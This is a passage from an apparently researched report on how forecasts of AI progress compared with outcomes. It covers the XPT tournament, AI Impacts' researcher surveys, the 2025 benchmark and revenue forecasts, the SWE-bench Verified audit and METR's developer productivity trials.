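XPT participants also underestimated spending on training. One team forecast that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $25 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts, but Epoch AI had already put the figure for 2023 at $60 million. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. In 2023, the institute reported in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that the forecast for 2024 was already wrong.

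Cotra thought this would lead to another surprise. XPT participants had forecast that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while she expected one to cost over $1 billion by 2025. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, well below her figure but already more than twice what the participants had expected for 2030.

The Metaculus forecasts overestimated progress in computing, while the tournament forecasts greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. These results are compatible because the Metaculus questions concerned chip prices and the size of the world's supercomputers, which depend on a whole industry, whereas a single company can decide to spend ten times as much on its next model. In these years, such decisions affected language models more than industry-wide trends did.

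### Experts, crowds and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

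Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, which offset part of their advantage on AI. At the median, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so these forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

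The superforecasters expected too little progress in AI but too much in the climate technologies of hydrogen and carbon removal, which is evidence against attributing their AI errors to a general caution about new technology. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Similarly, the AI researchers in Armstrong and Sotala's collection who worked on human-level AI gave earlier dates than their colleagues. If people generally expect faster progress in their own field, the XPT's AI experts may have been more accurate because their field happened to speed up.

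Another difference is that removing carbon dioxide on a large scale requires companies to build plants, pay for energy and find customers, whereas an AI system can set a benchmark record as soon as one laboratory has trained it. The forecasters may have been wrong about how long carbon removal would take to leave the laboratory and about how fast AI would improve inside it, but two climate questions are too few to settle this.

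No group of individual forecasters beat either simple baseline, the no-change forecast or an extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the baselines' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change forecast would have done very badly on MATH, so the result does not mean that people should have used it to forecast AI progress.

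Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend. The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose views on the long-term risks to trust, but it found no consistent relation between that accuracy and those views.

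### One surprise or several?

Language models came to dominate all four AI tests in the XPT and both benchmarks on which Steinhardt's first forecasters did badly. Someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would get all of them wrong for the same reason, as with the five milestones from the 2016 survey that ChatGPT met at once.

The effect of dependence between the tests can be roughly calculated for the XPT. Suppose each percentage in the table is the probability that a group gave to at least as much progress as occurred. If the forecasts were unbiased and calibrated, these percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the four tests were also independent, the chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of one as low as the experts' 24.6% would be about 4%. If all four tests depended on a single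 event, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts, so the experts' result would not be unusual.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard approximation for *n* equally correlated errors treats them as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of errors = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Four errors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent errors, or to 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody knows the correlation between the errors on these four questions, but together they may well contain little more information than one or two independent errors.

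The 2023 results suggest that the correlation between errors on MMLU and MATH is high. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further set the MATH record. A forecaster who did not expect a model of that quality would have been too low on both. The vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest also support this. Errors there were small and in opposite directions, whereas one would expect large errors if the forecasters had underestimated AI as a whole.

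Still, the surprises came from different events. Minerva caused the first error on MATH, but XPT participants could take it into account before they submitted their final forecasts, so their later error needs another explanation. GPT-4 was released after they had finished. The Olympiad result came more than two years after GPT-4, when developers had trained models to reason at length before answering. The gains also had somewhat different causes. Steinhardt attributed most of the 2023 gain on MMLU to larger models, but almost half of his estimated gain on MATH to training on step-by-step solutions.

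It seems reasonable to count two or three surprises in these tournaments instead of six or more. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, three errors would all be too slow one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a lasting bias. The size of the errors makes it somewhat stronger, because several results were in the far tail of the forecasts and not just above the median. The Metaculus tournament adds some independent evidence, because its largest errors included image benchmarks as well as text, and Prieto saw no obvious common cause.

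Adding more language benchmarks to the same tournament would do little to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments with horizons of six to 24 months and a separate record for each type of forecaster. Repeated rounds would be more informative because participants would know about the last surprise before they forecast again. If they still underestimated progress in several rounds, it would be much harder to attribute the errors to a single unexpected model.

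## How AI researchers changed their dates after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, so its surveys can show how a large group of forecasters revised their views after a surprise. It ran the first survey in 2016 and repeated it in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, in October 2023 with 2,778, and in December 2024 with 1,580. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

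The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller, randomly chosen group of respondents instead answers a question about the full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses the machines. The table gives the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

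| Round | HLMI | Wait | Full automation of labour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

Most of these dates come from Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round. The 2016 date for full automation comes from a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, which cites an appendix to their paper. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and the dates for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

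The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but researchers' estimate of the wait got shorter. If they had kept saying "45 years", the date would have slipped to 2067. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a date of 2059 (changed to 2060 after later data cleaning) and pointed out that the wait had become about eight years shorter in six years. The steady date suggests that researchers thought AI was advancing about as fast as they had expected. Not everyone agreed that summer. Google published Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark while the survey was under way, and in August Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI ten years earlier.

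Over the next 14 months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. In proportion, these revisions were almost the same size, shortening the wait for HLMI by 37% and the wait for full automation by 35%. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this cut the wait from about seven years to four. By December 2024 the waits had shrunk again, by 25% for HLMI and 20% for full automation.

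### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from the survey responses, and nobody had to give that year as an answer. As in 2016, it fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability and then averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. It isn't the middle answer, although people often call it the median forecast.

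The answers themselves were much rounder numbers. In 2023, the respondents who named years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and 40, 70 and 100 years until the same chances of full automation.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to test how much the result depends on the method, starting with the choice of curve. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and for more than 15% of the answers the fit was extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

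How the curves are combined matters far more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 31%, but the median is 5%. A minority with early dates raises the mean for near years, and a minority of sceptics lowers it for distant years, so the averaged curve rises early and then approaches certainty very slowly. For full automation, researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%.

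| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 for full automation, while the published figure is 2116.) The 80% date for full automation is more than seven centuries after the 50% date with the mean, but much closer to it with the median. If the two questions stay separate, the median gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones, so the 2073 in the last row is mostly a result of merging the questions.

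Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, but the other candidates have worse problems. Averaging the years fails because some people answered "never", which the survey team entered as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is 784,000 years. The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme answers more weight. It combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, where the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% can reduce the combined figure to zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

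Researchers also disagree more than a single date can show. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Many respondents seem unaware of this disagreement. In the 2023 survey, some respondents rated how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 44% of them answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

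### Two wording effects

Respondents give later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. In 2023, half of them named years, and their combined answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040. The other half gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 40 years away, and their combined answers put the 50% chance at 2057. The same thing happens with narrower questions. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could fully automate the job of retail salesperson by 2043 was 50%. About 85% of those who named years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

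The difference in wording also explains why the 2016 forecast for high-school essays looked exactly right in one half of the sample and three years too late in the combined figure. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 combines two dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023.

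The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in 2023, and harder to justify. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the group's two forecasts can't both be right unless respondents understood the questions differently.

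Differences between the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation may have affected the forecasts. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. (The most common suggestions in 2023 were jobs in computing and mathematics.) Thinking about the hardest case first could well lead them to give a later date for full automation. Some people may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or forecast when employers will adopt the machines, though the question tells them not to.

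Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys. However, they describe HLMI as machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical person, which would make the gap look more reasonable than it is. The survey's definitions set the same high standard for tasks as for occupations.

Reporting a single date from the survey therefore means choosing one of the two questions, and most writers choose HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date or probability from either question; six of those used only HLMI, and one used both. This is why he merged the two questions. The merged date of 2073 could be criticized for averaging incompatible answers and representing nobody's opinion. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined, but replies that AI Impacts already merges answers about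 years with answers about probabilities, which are also incompatible. Without any merging, the survey would have four separate headline dates. He prefers to quote two points on the curve and say that researchers think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

A wording effect distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts individual dates. If the HLMI question always produces dates that are too early by the same amount, the difference between two rounds is still correct. The 2023 revision went in the same direction for tasks and occupations and was the same size as a share of the remaining wait, which makes it better evidence than any single date in the series.

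### How much of the 2023 shift is real revision?

The survey draws a new sample each time, so its forecast dates can change even if no individual changes their mind. AI Impacts has not published a count of people who answered more than once, and its *FAQ* says only that some presumably remember an earlier round. Even if all 738 respondents from 2022 had answered again, they would have made up only 27% of the 2023 sample. The two rounds are best read as separate samples of the field, so comparing their dates depends on whether the two groups of respondents are similar.

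In 2016 and 2022 the survey covered only researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences with the full sample and found very similar opinions wherever they checked, so the new venues probably explain little of the shift in dates.

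Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Such rates are normal for a survey with around 20,000 invitations, but they leave a lot of room for self-selection. This could create a trend in the answers only if the kind of person who replies changed, perhaps because ChatGPT made the subject more exciting. The 2016 invitation did not mention the subject, but the 2023 invitation described it as "the future of AI progress", which might have attracted people with strong views about it.

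Several findings suggest that changes in who responded had only a small effect. In 2023 only about 10% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, so an influx of enthusiasts can't have moved the average very far. The largest difference between groups reported in the 2023 paper is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had come from this group, that would explain roughly 11 years of the 13-year shift, and the actual change in the sample must have been far smaller. People educated in Asia were also less likely than others to reply in 2023, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

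Questions about what would happen after HLMI provide another check on the makeup of the 2023 sample. In all three rounds up to 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years. If the 2023 sample had contained many more people who expect dramatic change from AI, these figures would probably have risen.

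Changes to the questionnaire are a possible cause that is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions since 2022. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move an answer by decades, so changing the questions that come before might move it by a few years. It would be surprising, though, if reordering had shortened the predicted waits for both HLMI and full automation by about the same proportion. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. For full automation, Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who named years and found that a difference this large between the rounds would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

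Most of the 2023 shift therefore looks like a real change of opinion in the field, but the survey can't show what caused it. ChatGPT, GPT-4, several rival chatbots and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI came out between the two rounds. Researchers could have changed their dates because of the systems or because of what colleagues were saying about them.

The further five-year move by December 2024 is less certain. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts received 2,052 responses but kept only 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If earlier surveys kept similar people, the results are not fully comparable. The survey team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team draws its names. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do,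 the recent dates are later than a representative sample would give, and the real shift may have been larger.

### Shorter forecasts, and milestones already met

The dates for HLMI can't be scored yet, but the later rounds also repeated the 32 narrower milestones of 2016. The average date for these milestones moved a year earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and Grace and colleagues found earlier dates for 21 of them and later dates for 11. Alexander suspected that researchers simply choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If they did that every time, a milestone "ten years away" in 2022 would still have been ten years away in 2023, and the average date would have moved later by the 14 months between the rounds. The respondents were therefore reacting to something other than habit, although they revised these dates far less than their dates for HLMI.

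The one-year average probably understates the revision, because AI had already met some of the milestones. The organisers kept all 32 on the list whether or not they thought AI had reached them. By Alexander's dates, AI could write simple Python code in 2021, but AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 and 2023 when this would become feasible. Levermore had judged ten of the milestones met by February 2023, eight months before the 2023 round. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the method gives a future date even when a respondent thinks AI can already do the task. This made the published forecasts for these milestones almost certain to be too late and left their dates little room to move earlier.

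Forecasts for other milestones moved later. In 2016, the median respondent gave laundry folding and the Atari milestone each a 50% chance of being reached by the end of 2021, but the combined forecast in 2023 put both within the next ten years.

The combined 2023 forecasts gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. The 2016 forecasts had predicted slower progress in code, text and audio than actually occurred, so these milestones might also be reached early. The forecasts can't be shown to have predicted progress too soon until 2028 is over. Deciding whether a milestone has been met before then requires judgements like those Levermore made about essays and translations, such as which listeners the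 song must fool and how much a person may help with the website.

The 2023 dates for harder work were much later. Researchers gave even odds to AI replicating a high-quality machine learning paper within 12 years and to AI researching and writing one within 19. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, slightly before it could do their own research. They forecast theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years, by 2045. That was earlier than the 2016 date, but even the revised forecast looks too slow, because people in 2026 are already arguing about whether AI has reached that standard.

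## Forecasts for 2025: benchmark scores, revenue and productivity

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey about AI in 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people made forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised the answers, and Epoch AI later compared them with what happened.

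The respondents were volunteers, and most had come across the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the combined forecast in AI Impacts' survey was 2042. AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Almost three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. The respondents' accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a typical AI researcher would have done.

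Five of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine learning problems. It scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld has several hundred simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Another question asked for the combined revenue run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

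| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue run rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than those in the first year of Steinhardt's contest, when the odds of a correct answer on MATH ended up almost three doublings above the forecast. The largest error in the 2025 forecasts, on Cybench, was about one and a half doublings. The forecast was too low for OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified, by about the same number of doublings.

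Some of the results are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google's testers ran on only five of the seven problems, and other new models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score is for a somewhat different test than the one people had forecast.

About a third of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, varying from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average suggests excellent calibration, but it is based on five events rather than several hundred, because all the answers to one question depend on the same outcome. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

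### Starting values that went stale

OpenAI announced a new model, o3, on 20 December 2024, in the middle of the survey. It reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. The score OpenAI reported was already higher than the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

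The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly by chance, because of this timing. Epoch AI reports that the median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. The median of both groups combined was within a point of the result. If the survey had closed on 19 December, the FrontierMath forecast would have been another large underestimate.

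The later group may have started from too high a number. OpenAI had produced the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured a best score of 18.7% for o3. The final result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores than the developers' tests.

On Cybench, the organisers unknowingly gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same improvement in odds from the correct starting point, they would have forecast 71% instead of 62%, which would have removed a little under half of the error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found another reason for the low forecast. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published the new record itself.

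### Did faulty problems hold down SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Some respondents expected scores to rise quickly to around 90% and stop there, as they had on earlier benchmarks. Others started from an outdated score of 55%, when o3's reported score was already about 72%, but this can't explain the error because it should have made their forecasts lower. (The organisers did not accept o3's figure because they believed it was the best of five attempts.) *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on this benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

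Faults in the benchmark are a possible explanation, but they were reported too late for any of these forecasters to consider. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes the description had not asked for.

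Models passed some of those 82 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible, apparently because it had seen the projects' code or release notes in training. If the record-holder also solved 31 of the faulty problems, it solved about 89% of the rest, close to the 88% that respondents had forecast for the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is only slightly above the record of 80.9% and below the forecast.

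This suggests that the faults explain much of the overshoot. But the same audit found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Models may therefore have scored higher on the sound problems than their ability justified, and a clean test could have given a score below 89%.

Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems capped the score near 80%, because it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. Together, the models it had run had solved 87% of the problems. Later scores show that there was no firm cap. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which required passing at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic produced this figure itself and says that the model keeps its lead over its predecessor when problems it may have memorised are removed. The forecast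 of 88% was therefore only a few months too early for the published score. It is much harder to tell how far off it was as a forecast of programming ability, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Revenue

The respondents were among the people who expected the fastest AI progress, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They expected it to grow 3.4-fold from the figure in the survey, which was outdated because it combined recent estimates for Anthropic and xAI with OpenAI's run rate from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $6.4 billion. Growing 3.4-fold from there would have brought revenue to about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

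Some people may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the year-end run rate, which is much higher when revenue is growing fast. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the run rate and only two clearly meant the yearly total. Anyone who multiplied the figure in the survey by an expected growth rate would also have got a run rate, even if they hadn't noticed the difference.

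Cotra, who came third in the survey, made nearly the same error. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and forecast revenue of about $17 billion. When she reviewed her answers, she first thought she had confused the run rate with the yearly total, which had turned out very close to $17 billion. She then realised she had probably multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. Applying the same growth rate to the corrected starting figure gives about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer to the result.

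Cotra pointed out that she had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, the reverse of the errors people usually attribute to AI forecasts. Her rank also shows that careful respondents made the revenue error too. OpenAI had projected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, and the organisers had given respondents this figure, so even those who relied on it had little reason to expect a total of $30 billion.

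### Capital spending

Financial analysts similarly underestimated how much large technology companies would spend on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI data centres. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that analysts' average forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 had implied growth of about 20% for the year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. If spending grows by 50%, a forecast of 20% growth makes the predicted total a fifth too low. Analysts update their starting point each year, so this error doesn't compound, but they seem to have carried the same low growth rate into 2025.

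Analysts' average forecast for 2026 had reached $527 billion by the time of the Goldman Sachs report. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave a 75% chance that spending would exceed $500 billion, according to *AI Forecasting*. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion, up 77% on the previous year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The companies can still change their plans before the year ends, but Lee will almost certainly be right, and the analysts' average will probably be too low for a third year.

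Analysts had more information than most AI forecasters, because companies tell investors how much they intend to spend. This may have made underestimates more likely, since a forecast close to a company's stated plan will be too low whenever the company raises that plan during the year. Capital spending shows only how much companies expect to sell or how much computing they expect to need, and they can be wrong about both.

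### Biological risk

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts score 0.26 on the Brier scale, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI decides these ratings itself. It changed its rating system in April 2025, so the organisers had to judge whether the new biological rating met the old definition. In May they had expected to leave that question unresolved.

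Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new biological threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could also receive the higher rating if it gave useful help to people with only basic training. These respondents had underestimated how soon a model would do this.

Biologists made a larger error on a better-defined question. For a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems in virology laboratories. Most of the experts expected this no earlier than 2030. Tests run with the organisation that built the benchmark then showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

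The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model had passed this test. The experts expected this fivefold increase in the 2030s, but the condition for it had already been met, or nearly met, when they answered. A high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work, so the experts were wrong about when a model would pass the test but may still have been right about how hard the work is.

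### METR's trial of software developers

The best evidence that forecasters expected too much from AI in 2025 comes from an experiment with programmers. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large, well-established open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's models of early 2025.

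Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time a job took by 24%. Outside experts in economics expected a reduction of 39%, and those in machine learning expected 38%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This finding is probably more general than the slowdown, and METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows developers down. The 16 participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI assistant to add, and the projects had high code standards that the assistants often didn't meet. Someone writing a small program in an unfamiliar language might have gained a lot from the same tools.

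In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, but it concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the experiment's data are unreliable. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they did not want to work without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, the experiment compares only the remaining tasks and will tend to underestimate the productivity gain.

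METR (2026) nevertheless published rough estimates. Among developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, because METR could not complete the experiment and considered the data too compromised to rely on. But METR thinks the AI tools of late 2025 probably sped developers up. If the estimate for the original developers is about right, their forecast of 24% was about a year too early, a much smaller error than it appears from the first trial alone.

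Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but the gap between belief and measurement in the original result shows why their answers need checking. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied, and it suspects that they had this gap in mind. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

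### Too slow on benchmarks and too fast on usefulness?

Many writers believe that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how soon it will matter. Hanania accepts that the forecasts of rapid improvement were right but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later.

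The forecasts for 2025 only partly fit the claim about benchmarks. The biologists greatly underestimated progress, but the AI Digest respondents underestimated it on two benchmarks, overestimated it on one and were close on the other two. The AI Digest respondents had an advantage over earlier forecasters, since anyone who followed AI closely in late 2024 knew about the surprises on MATH and MMLU. The biologists had less reason to follow those results. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

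The trial of developers supports the claim about usefulness, but revenue clearly goes against it. Another question in the AI Digest survey gives the claim only weak support. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. However, public worry is a poor measure of usefulness, and Epoch AI suspects that respondents just picked a small round number.

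Forecasts can be too low for revenue and too high for productivity because the two measure different things. Revenue depends on what customers are willing to pay, and a developer who wrongly believes that AI saves a fifth of the working day may pay for it. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of a nearly fivefold rise in revenue, though. Customers also use AI for writing, looking things up and programming in unfamiliar areas, where it may help much more than it helped METR's experts. Forecasters may well have underestimated how many people would find AI worth paying for and overestimated how much it would help experts with their hardest work.

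Neither result is strong enough to support a general rule. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the revenue, so that forecast depended on the success of two companies. The productivity result is based on 16 people in one line of work. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover more kinds of task. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one.

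By mid-August, AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence. It was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where several systems got a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Her forecasts for practical organisation were about right. She could not find a clear case of AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, though she thought it might be possible, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond it. The gap between mathematics and party planning came from how much she had underestimated progress in mathematics. She had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to favour AI, and she relied on two AI models for much of the scoring.

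## Extrapolating task length, and the AI 2027 scenario

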